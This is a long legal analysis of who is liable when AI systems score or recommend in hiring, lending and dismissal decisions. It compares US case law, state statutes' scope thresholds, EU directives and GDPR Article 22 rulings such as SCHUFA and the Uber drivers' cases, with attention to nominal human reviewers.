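An appeals court ruled for the hospital because Buck had not relied entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer is liable when a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to bring about a penalty such as dismissal, and proximately causes it. Buck's judgment was also a proximate cause, but it didn't supersede the supervisors' conduct. The hospital argued that an independent investigation should clear the employer, but the Court replied that an employer whose investigation relies on facts from the biased supervisor has effectively delegated part of the fact-finding to that supervisor. The employer is not liable if it dismisses the worker for reasons unrelated to the biased input.

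This account of causation fits many joint decisions well. A reviewer who checks a refusal using only the data and score on the system's screen is like Buck, who read a file that the supervisors had helped to write. Under Staub's reasoning, the check would break the chain only if the reviewer found separate grounds for the refusal.

But Staub also requires hostility and an intention to cause the penalty, and a model has neither. A claimant could look for them in the people behind the model. A designer might have chosen a feature to exclude older applicants, which would come close to the original rule. More often, the bias will come from a source such as a manager's unfair ratings of older staff, which later became training data. That manager may have been hostile, but probably never intended a stranger to lose a job at another company years later.

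The rule therefore cannot apply unchanged to a system without intent. A court could drop the intent requirement, but it would then be applying ordinary proximate cause to a statute that forbids intentional discrimination. Applicants have a better option in disparate-impact law, which covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever the motive. In such a claim against an employer, the system's score and the reviewer's signature are both part of the employer's own hiring process.

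### Mobley v. Workday

It is harder to hold the vendor liable, since employment discrimination law mostly applies to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that it was a software vendor not covered by the discrimination statutes, and it has since stressed that its customers can use or ignore its AI features.

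In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on an agency theory. Federal anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it traditional functions such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs them. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

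The same distinction helps explain why CoreLogic fared better than Workday. WinnResidential had chosen CrimSAFE's criteria, so that product was closer to the spreadsheet. Mobley, by contrast, alleged that Workday's tools learned from data and recommended some candidates over others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employers would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as the employers' agent. Under her ruling, it can be if it has a discriminatory purpose. Knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects is not enough, and Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday had such a purpose, so she dismissed his intentional-discrimination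 claims.

The human decision-maker became more prominent the following year, when Mobley asked to notify other applicants so that they could join his age claim. Workday objected that its software does not recommend or screen out anyone and that employers use it differently. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of applicants aged forty and over. She held that a system can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting people, and that whether the system disadvantages older applicants was a question common to the collective, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period at issue.

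Lin could take this approach because she treated the injury as happening before the employer's decision. To get an order stopping the practice, an applicant need only show that the system denied them the chance to compete on equal terms and that they intend to apply through it again. A reviewer's later choice cannot break the chain of causation, because the injury has already happened. To award damages for a lost job, however, the court may have to consider each applicant's qualifications. Employers' behaviour could also matter to the main claim. If most of them ignored the scores, Mobley's lawyers would have trouble proving that the scores caused any disparity in hiring.

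In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that disparate-impact protection under federal age law excludes job applicants, a position two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted, as HR Dive reported. Further rulings followed in May and June, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). A magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests that Workday ran at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how the tools performed, and Lin let California discrimination claims go ahead. On July 6 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age-law question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The parties were still gathering evidence, and no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

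Federal support for such claims has weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. President Trump later ordered the commission to stop using disparate-impact theory in its enforcement work, which leaves private claimants to test the agency argument largely on their own.

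### Users who could have checked

A German court has considered a looser kind of human check, in which members of the public read an AI summary. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". People who ran that search saw an AI Overview that described the publisher as known for dubious practices and associated it with unrelated companies. The overview cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

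The publisher and an affiliated company sought an injunction. Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The regional court rejected this in LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May. It held that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule where people read only the headlines on a front page, provided the headline makes a complete statement by itself. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its claimed usefulness if readers had to check every link.

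That last point applies to many joint decisions. A developer that sells a system on the promise of saving reviewers' time has a weak argument that reviewers should have repeated the system's work. The court also worried that the publisher would be left unprotected against some of the false claims. The linked websites had never made those claims, so the publisher could not have sued them, and Google would also have escaped liability if it had to act only on obvious violations.

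The judgment is still a limited precedent for hiring or lending. Google's statement harmed the publisher's reputation once people read it, whether or not they acted on it, whereas a wrongful score usually harms an applicant through someone's decision. The court granted an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and the publisher did not have to prove a lost sale. The court refused to prohibit one further accusation because it did not appear in the overviews and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. It based this refusal on freedom of expression, so the reasoning doesn't apply directly to reviewers, but it shows that the court did not attribute to Google every conclusion readers might draw.

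Google said it would appeal the German ruling (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the judgment as part of a convergence, with courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm reaching similar positions under different statutes. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *AI and Liability* (2026), arguing that the law should treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies could otherwise escape liability for mistakes by replacing human staff with machines. His argument is persuasive for a deployer's own system, but it is less helpful for deciding the liability of a developer whose customer makes the final decision.

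### European rules on liability for AI

The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have excluded many joint human and AI decisions. The directive would have helped people bring fault-based civil claims, partly through a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Recital 15, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excluded cases in which the system only provided information or advice and a person assessed the situation and then acted. The Commission reasoned that the AI output in such cases did not come between the human act and the damage, so tracing the damage to that act would be no harder than in a case without AI.

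This reasoning works for a claim against the reviewer or the reviewer's employer. The applicant knows who refused the application and can ask whether that person was careless. It works badly for a claim against the developer, because both the output and the reviewer come between the developer's fault and the harm. The applicant would have to find out why the model recommended refusal and show that the reviewer relied on the recommendation. If the reviewer had reasonably trusted a system that nobody at the firm could inspect, suing the reviewer would achieve nothing.

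The recital would thus have set a threshold for the directive's scope, and a human assessment could have kept a case from meeting it. It left open whether a ten-second approval counts as an assessment. Even within the directive's scope, the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, and the reviewer's decision matters at that step. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and that there is no current proposal to replace it.

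The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) takes a very different approach. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but courts have to presume some of these in certain circumstances:

- **Defect:** A court presumes one if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
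- **Causation:** A court presumes the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty:** A court presumes the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they cannot fully prove is at least likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a defective system misses tumours on scans and a radiologist approves its result after ten seconds. A court would presume causation if a patient showed that the system had this defect and that her tumour went undetected. The manufacturer might rebut that presumption by proving that the radiologist had studied the scan and reached the same conclusion before seeing the system's output.

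If both the defect and the radiologist's carelessness caused the harm, Article 13 prevents the developer from citing that carelessness to reduce what it owes the patient. The developer can still seek a contribution from the hospital where national law allows. The rule nearly abolishes the reviewer defence, although a court could still find that the defect did not cause the harm at all.

But the directive covers only some kinds of loss. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work. Under its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. So the directive could help the patient with the missed tumour, but ordinarily not someone who wrongly loses a job, a loan or an apartment. American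 negligence law, too, often denies compensation for purely financial loss.

Those European claims still fall under other rules, including national laws on fault, which can be more generous to claimants than American law when causation is uncertain. Silva Urdaneta compares Spain and France and, in the abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog, points to the doctrine of loss of chance, which lets a court compensate someone for a lost opportunity in proportion to its likelihood. In the invented firm's less favourable case, where careful review would have saved only 37 percent of the applicants, a French court could in principle award each applicant about 37 percent of the loss instead of nothing.

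## Statutory thresholds in the United States

An applicant can sue over a lost chance, or on any other ground, only after learning that an AI system played a part in the refusal. Several US states and New York City have passed laws that apply before a lawsuit, requiring firms to warn applicants about a system, test it for bias or explain a refusal. Each law needs a scope threshold that defines which systems it covers. Legislators and regulators have worded this threshold in at least six ways since 2021. Under some of these wordings, a firm can avoid the law by adding a human reviewer who does almost nothing.

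### Controlling factors and substantial factors

Virginia's HB 747, a February 2024 bill, would have applied to AI systems "specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a controlling factor in making," decisions about matters such as credit, work and housing. The first version of California's AB 2930, from the same month, also used "controlling factor". Neither version defined the term, according to *Report Supplement* (2024), a compilation of state AI bills by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Neither bill became law.

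In ordinary English, a controlling factor is one that settles the matter. A firm could argue that a recommendation never controls the outcome if staff are free to reject it, while an applicant could answer that it does if nobody ever rejects it, whoever signs the decision. Both readings are plausible, and a firm would have learned which was right only when somebody sued it. The words "specifically intended" gave Virginia's vendors a further argument, because a vendor could describe its product as advisory and rely on that description regardless of how customers used the scores.

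California's legislators soon changed the wording, and by July 2024 AB 2930 covered systems that were a "substantial factor", defined as an element "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision process. Colorado enacted a similar test that year, under which a substantial factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome and come from an AI system. The definition also included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that served as a basis for the decision.

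Under a but-for test, a court has to ask whether the output changed the particular result. Under Colorado's 2024 test, it was enough that the output was "capable" of changing it. The system's recommendation could alter any of the invented firm's 100,000 decisions, so the test would be met whether unaided reviewers would have refused 30 percent or 60 percent of the wrongly refused applicants. Adding a reviewer would not help the firm either, because a recommendation that someone may reject can still alter the outcome.

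Colorado's test was also very broad. A two-paragraph AI summary of a job applicant's CV would have counted as AI-generated content about a consumer, and a manager who read it before deciding would probably have been using it as a basis for the decision. The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

Connecticut has kept the older phrase "substantial factor" in SB 5, signed on May 27, 2026. The law covers employment technology whose outputs are "a substantial factor used to make or materially influence" a decision, as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026). The law firm thinks this captures many tools already common in workplaces. Shipman & Goodwin's summary, *AI Bill Passes General Assembly Broad Workforce Bill Follows*, lists scores, ranks, constraints, recommendations and classifications as examples of outputs, but it treats being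 a substantial factor and materially influencing a decision as alternatives. The quoted wording is a little more demanding, because the output has to be a substantial factor whether it is used to make the decision or to materially influence it.

Employers who meet the Connecticut threshold must tell employees and applicants about the technology. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, only the state attorney general can enforce that duty. An employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying it relied on an AI tool.

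### New York City's weighting rule

New York City took a different approach in Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021. Employers must have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools for bias, and must notify candidates before using them. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. In 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule limiting that phrase to three situations:

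- The employer relies only on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- The output is one of several criteria but is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set".
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The second situation depends on the output's weight relative to other criteria, not its effect on the result. The rule applies if an employer gives a score 40 percent of the weight and the interview and references 30 percent each, but not if each counts for a third. Yet a score worth a third can easily decide who gets the job when candidates have equally good interviews and similar references, and a score worth 40 percent may make no difference if every candidate gets roughly the same one.

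The rule suits an employer that adds up points on a form. It works poorly for a recruiter who looks at a score and a CV and then uses her judgment, because she has no weights to report. If she approves each result in ten seconds without opening the CV, she is relying on the output alone, and the rule should cover her employer. But the employer may reply that the CV was on her screen and that she gave it more weight than the score, which an inspector would struggle to disprove.

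### What "materially influence" means in Colorado

As enacted, Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, has a two-part definition, and a system must meet both parts. Its output must be a "non-de minimis factor" used in making the decision, meaning more than a trifling one. The output must also be one that "affects the outcome", including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

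The words "affects the outcome" sound like a but-for test, since an output has not, in the usual sense, affected a result that would have been the same without it. The history supports this reading, because the legislature replaced a test of what an output could do with a test of what it does. The structure of the definition supports it too. If every score with more than a trifling role automatically affected the outcome, the second requirement would add almost nothing to the first, and courts generally try to give each part of a statute some effect. Another provision excludes tools that summarise information without producing a score or other inference "that materially influences an outcome or a decision", so the legislature apparently thought that some scores would not have a material influence.

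The listed examples support the opposite reading. A system ranks or recommends before anyone knows the result, and the closing phrase is about how a decision is made, which can change even when the decision doesn't. Suppose a reviewer adopts a recommendation to refuse an applicant whom he would have refused anyway. The recommendation altered how he reached the decision, and it would also be one of the causes under the NESS test.

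The law's timing is a stronger argument for the softer reading. A deployer has to post or give notice before it uses a system to materially influence a decision, when it cannot know which results the system will change. It may not know afterwards either. If unaided reviewers at the invented firm would have made 60 percent of the wrongful refusals anyway, the firm would, under the stricter reading, owe explanations to 1,900 people it could not identify. If it applied a more-likely-than-not test to each case, nobody would get an explanation.

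A court could partly reconcile the two readings by applying the but-for question to the system as a whole. A tool that changes some results would then count as affecting outcomes, and the firm would have to notify every applicant. But the duties that follow a refusal depend on whether the system materially influenced the decision about that particular person, so the court would still have to choose between the readings for each applicant. The softer reading seems better for the initial notice. The text leaves doubt about which reading applies to the later duties, and much depends on who has to prove what.

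### The attorney general's presumption

Colorado's legislature allowed the state attorney general to clarify the definition through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The attorney general's office published two candidate standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Department of Law, August 2026).

Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", not merely because another factor mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it was "not a substantial factor", which might be the case if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". If an AI score counted for 20 percent of a hiring decision and the interview for 60 percent, the score would be more than de minimis under Standard 1 but might well be de minimis under Standard 2. Standard 2 brought back the phrase "substantial factor", which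 the legislature had just removed, with a narrower meaning than it had in 2024.

Both standards contained the same presumption. An output such as a score, ranking or recommendation would count as a material influence if it met three conditions:

1. It concerned the individual.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened what the decision-maker saw.
3. It was consistent with the outcome.

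The deployer could then rebut the presumption, and the evidence for doing so differed more between the standards than their definitions suggest. Under Standard 1, a deployer could show that the reviewer recorded an independent judgment before the output became available, never looked at the output, or decided against it. It could also show that a documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, settled the case. Under Standard 2, it could show that the reviewer had examined substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide on that basis.

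A judgment recorded before the reviewer sees the score is much better evidence than the judge's later statement in Loomis's case that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Standard 2 does not require reviewers to record their judgment first. A reviewer could see a low score, read the file, agree with the score and still satisfy the test, even though the score may have influenced how she read everything in the file. But Standard 2 does exclude a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a case and has authority and perhaps knowledge but hasn't examined anything.

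Neither standard would let a deployer escape just by asserting that the result would have been the same. The attorney general therefore did not treat the second part of the definition as a but-for test that the state must prove. An output that matches the outcome counts unless the deployer produces evidence of independence or of other, weightier information.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says that the revised draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2. The Chamber welcomed that choice but argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool will trigger the presumption every time.

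That is true, and the invented firm shows how often it would happen. The system recommends 20,000 refusals. Nominal reviewers confirm 19,750 of them and careful reviewers confirm 17,000, and all of those refusals match the output. The presumption therefore covers both kinds of review, and they can be distinguished only in the rebuttal, for which the firm has the records. A presumption would be unfair if it were final, but this one mostly decides who has to produce the evidence.

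Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19. Staney, who writes about hiring, quotes a presumption that applies when an output such as a score or ranking is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". He writes that an employer needs evidence about the person who decided to rebut it, including any other material they examined, the time they had and their power to reject the output. Evidence about time would not help a firm whose reviewers take ten seconds. Staney does not mention the earlier condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. If the final rule omits it, the presumption would also cover a manager who rejects a candidate the system recommended.

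A lawsuit leaves some doubt about when Colorado's rules will be enforced. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 and that enforcement was on hold in October. The legislature has since repealed that law, so xAI would presumably have to show that its objections also apply to the replacement, which is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

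### California's two rules

California's new privacy regulations also apply to automated decisions from January 1, 2027, but their threshold is much higher. A July 2024 draft had covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must do or have three things:

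- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

So a firm can take its system out of scope by employing a qualifying reviewer. The invented firm's careful reviewers would probably qualify, but its nominal reviewers would not, because nobody can analyse an application in ten seconds and a signature alone does not satisfy the definition. This exemption is better than one for any decision a person signs, but the 2,000 applicants whom careful reviewers wrongly refuse would still lose the notices and the access to information that the regulations provide. Unlike Colorado's law, the regulations also exempt many smaller businesses.

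The second California rule is SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, it applies to discipline and dismissal, but not to hiring. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted to stop businesses from relying entirely on what his office's press release called "robo bosses".

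The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". If a manager approves a dismissal in ten seconds, the employer can argue that it did not rely solely on the automated decision system (ADS), and that the dismissal is therefore subject to conditions rather than banned. Approval without any check would not meet those conditions, but the check need not be very independent, because the person doing it may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". The Supreme Court was sceptical of this kind of review in Staub's case.

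SB 947 also shifts the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the conditions. The operative text uses "deactivation" only here and otherwise refers to termination. Because the same sentence ends by referring to a "disciplinary or termination decision", a court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting error, though an employer would likely argue otherwise.

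### Four designs under each threshold

Suppose a firm could arrange its decisions in four ways. In the first, the system refuses people automatically. In the second, a person approves each refusal in ten seconds after seeing only the recommendation. In the third, the system ranks 1,000 applicants and a person reads only the top 50 files. In the fourth, the system writes a factual summary without a score, and a person reads the summary and the file before deciding. The entries for SB 947 assume that the firm is dismissing workers and that, in the third arrangement, a manager reads only the files of the 50 lowest-ranked.

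| Threshold | Automatic refusal | Ten-second approval | Ranking, top 50 seen | Summary, no score | Does a nominal reviewer change the result for automatic refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Controlling factor" (Virginia HB 747; first AB 2930) | In | Arguable | Probably in | Probably out | Possibly |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado 2024) | In | In | In | Probably in | No |
| "Substantial factor" (Connecticut SB 5) | In | Probably in | Probably in | Doubtful | Probably not |
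| Sole, heaviest or overruling criterion (New York City) | In | In, if the facts come out | In | Out | No, but proof is harder |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado SB 26-189) | In | In | In | Out | No |
| "Substantially replace" (California privacy rules) | In | In | In for the other 950 | Usually out | No, but proof is harder |
| "Solely" and "primarily" (California SB 947) | Banned | Conditions apply | Conditions probably apply | Probably out | Yes, the ban becomes conditions |

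Under most of these thresholds, adding a nominal reviewer, the simplest form of evasion, should not change a firm's legal status if the facts come out. The exceptions are SB 947 and the "controlling factor" threshold, which would have made this evasion easiest but never became law. The facts may be hard to establish, however, because the firm's records may show only that a trained employee with full authority approved the result. Under Colorado's presumption and SB 947's burden of proof, the firm bears the consequences of missing records.

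The ranking design works like an automatic refusal for the 950 applicants whose files never reach the human reviewer, even if she spends an hour on each of the other 50. Colorado's draft presumption covered such designs by including outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the related example of a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list, which also triggers the presumption. If someone signed a list of the 950 rejected names, that person would be a nominal reviewer, and the answers in the table's ten-second column would apply.

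In a dismissal, by contrast, only the workers whose files a manager opens are at risk of losing their jobs. Whether the employer relied "primarily" on the ranking would therefore depend on what the manager did with those 50 files.

Summaries are also harder to classify than the table suggests. Colorado's draft rules defined an "other inference" as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" reached by the technology. A summary that only lists an applicant's last four jobs contains no such inference, but calling that work history unstable is a characterization and could bring the tool back into scope. A summary with no inference can still mislead by leaving out the applicant's best qualification. The reviewer may never notice the omission, so a system can change the outcome and still fall outside the threshold.

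### The case for narrow wording and the case for broad wording

Business groups want narrow thresholds partly because broad ones may cover trivial tools. Before the Colorado rules appeared, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that "non-de minimis" is a much lower threshold than California's. It warned that unclear language could disrupt routine business and leave companies with conflicting duties in different states. The Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost of compliance and pointed out that the state had published no quantitative estimate of it. The Chamber also objected to the short notice and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations; if Staney's date is right, firms will have had about six weeks.

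The complaint about timing is reasonable, but the one about trivial tools is weaker in Colorado because SB 26-189 excludes calculators, spell-checkers, databases, ordinary spreadsheets and tools that only summarise or organise information. Narrow wording also does not always make the law clearer. "Controlling factor" was probably the narrowest phrase any of these legislators tried, yet nobody could have said with confidence what it covered. California's definition is narrow and fairly clear, but its clarity comes from the three-part test of human involvement, and regulators still have to find out what reviewers do in practice.

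The Chamber also asked Colorado to exclude tools that apply fixed, human-chosen criteria, such as eligibility cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. That reasoning would also exclude CrimSAFE, which only filtered records by the landlord's criteria but still helped keep Mikhail Arroyo out of an apartment for more than a year. A fixed rule can do serious harm when the data behind it are wrong or incomplete, even if the tool applying it has no discretion.

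Consumer groups pressed for the opposite change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The best argument for broad wording is that applicants lack the firm's evidence. If a firm owes an explanation only where the system changed the result, applicants need that evidence to prove they are entitled to it. Mikhail's mother waited eight months to learn which record had caused the trouble. Careful review does not fully solve this problem, because a reviewer may have no reason to doubt a false record that the applicant would immediately recognise as wrong. Excluding carefully reviewed decisions, as California does and Colorado's Standard 2 largely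 would, therefore denies some people the chance to correct the data as well as the chance of a second review.

A scope threshold that is too narrow also does more harm than one that is too broad, because people with good claims never learn that they have them, whereas an overly broad threshold leads firms to send some unnecessary notices and explanations. This favours a low threshold for notice and correction and a more demanding one for damages.

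Colorado's drafting makes it difficult to separate the threshold for notices from the threshold for liability, because "materially influence" is also a condition of the developer's liability in discrimination cases. The attorney general's presumption is an interpretation of the definition itself and is not obviously limited to notices. A claimant suing a developer will probably try to rely on it, and the developer will answer that a rule designed to get explanations to applicants should not decide who caused their loss. A judge who agrees with the developer may have to interpret "materially influence" differently for notices and for damages.

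## The European rule on solely automated decisions

Colorado's threshold depends on whether an AI output influenced a decision. The European Union set a much higher threshold in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's explanatory text gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention". The software need not be AI, so even a simple filter like CrimSAFE could fall under the rule if no person took part in the refusal.

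An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

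These rules apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. If the invented firm lets its system refuse people automatically, it needs one of the three exceptions and owes refused applicants these rights. If an employee signs each decision after ten seconds, Article 22, read literally, covers none of the 100,000 decisions. The signing takes about 280 hours a year. On that reading, refused applicants lose the right to ask for a human review because they are treated as having already had one. The GDPR's other duties, such as keeping personal data accurate, still apply.

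Joint guidelines from European data protection regulators, revised in 2018, state that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output without any actual influence on the result. The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and a firm accused of token review will usually reply that its staff do influence the result.

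### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of defence in April 2023, in cases that drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought with their union's support. Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, specialist staff then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

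The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the staff had contributed. Uber had not made clear the staff's qualifications or knowledge, and it had not heard the drivers in person before deciding. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and Uber owed the drivers an explanation. In October 2023 a lower court held that Uber still had not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

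The court was right not to be satisfied by the number of people involved. If the invented firm required two nominal signatures instead of one, it would spend about 560 hours a year on review, compared with 16,700 for careful review. The second reviewer would probably miss most of the errors that the first missed, because both would see the same screen for ten seconds.

The Ola ruling was mainly about transparency. The court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about allocating work. Such scores can affect a driver one ride at a time, without any single refusal for a reviewer to approve.

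The rulings make a company bear the consequences of poor evidence about its reviewers, much as Colorado's presumption does. But a court following them still has to judge the quality of the review from the company's own records. Later that year, the EU's highest court found a way to apply Article 22 without examining the reviewer.

### When a score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The agency disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual lending decisions, a similar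 argument to the one CoreLogic had made about landlords.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The judges worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
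2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The score therefore counts as a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the usual reading of Article 22, any real involvement by a bank employee means the second condition is not met. Under SCHUFA, that condition concerns the software's calculation of the score, in which no bank employee is involved. The employee matters only to the third condition, which depends on how closely refusals follow bad scores. Even if a bank employed qualified reviewers with full authority, the score would still be a decision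 if they nearly always followed it.

The judges' main practical reason was that the narrower reading would leave nobody to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. CoreLogic and WinnResidential had left Carmen Arroyo in a similar position.

SCHUFA's argument about who made the decision failed where CoreLogic's succeeded, but the two courts were answering different questions. Arroyo wanted to hold CoreLogic responsible for a discriminatory refusal, while OQ wanted access to information and the correction of her data. A court can reasonably accept a less direct causal link when ordering a company to explain a score than when ordering it to pay for a lost home.

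The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions under it can therefore produce them only if one of the three exceptions applies. A German statute regulates the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it validly authorised their creation. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to that court to decide whether the German exemption was good enough. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a comment by the law firm Bristows, stresses how far the judgment extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores to others.

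### How strongly is "strongly"?

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores were automatic or that Article 22 covers credit refusals. The doubtful step was calling the score a decision. For that step, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. They described this behaviour with terms such as "strongly", a "determining role" and "almost all cases", but gave no figure or method of measurement.

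At the invented firm, nominal reviewers confirm 19,750 of the system's 20,000 recommended refusals, or nearly 99 percent, which is "almost all" by any ordinary standard. Careful reviewers confirm 17,000, or 85 percent, and a court could decide either way on whether that is "almost all". If the careful reviewers had a much better system, with the same 15,000 correct refusals but only 250 wrong ones, and caught every error, they would still confirm 98 percent of its recommendations. The better system would therefore be more likely to count as the decision-maker, even though its reviewers made no mistakes.

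The US Chamber of Commerce made this objection to Colorado's presumption, but it is stronger against the European rule. A Colorado deployer mostly risks having to send notices and offer reviews, and it can rebut the presumption. A European credit agency may be breaking the law by calculating the score, and it may not know how its customers use that score. The same score could be a decision when it goes to one bank and only information when another bank's staff weigh it against income and savings. An agency could try to protect itself by contractually forbidding customers to rely mainly on its scores, but the clause would prove little if refusals still followed low scores.

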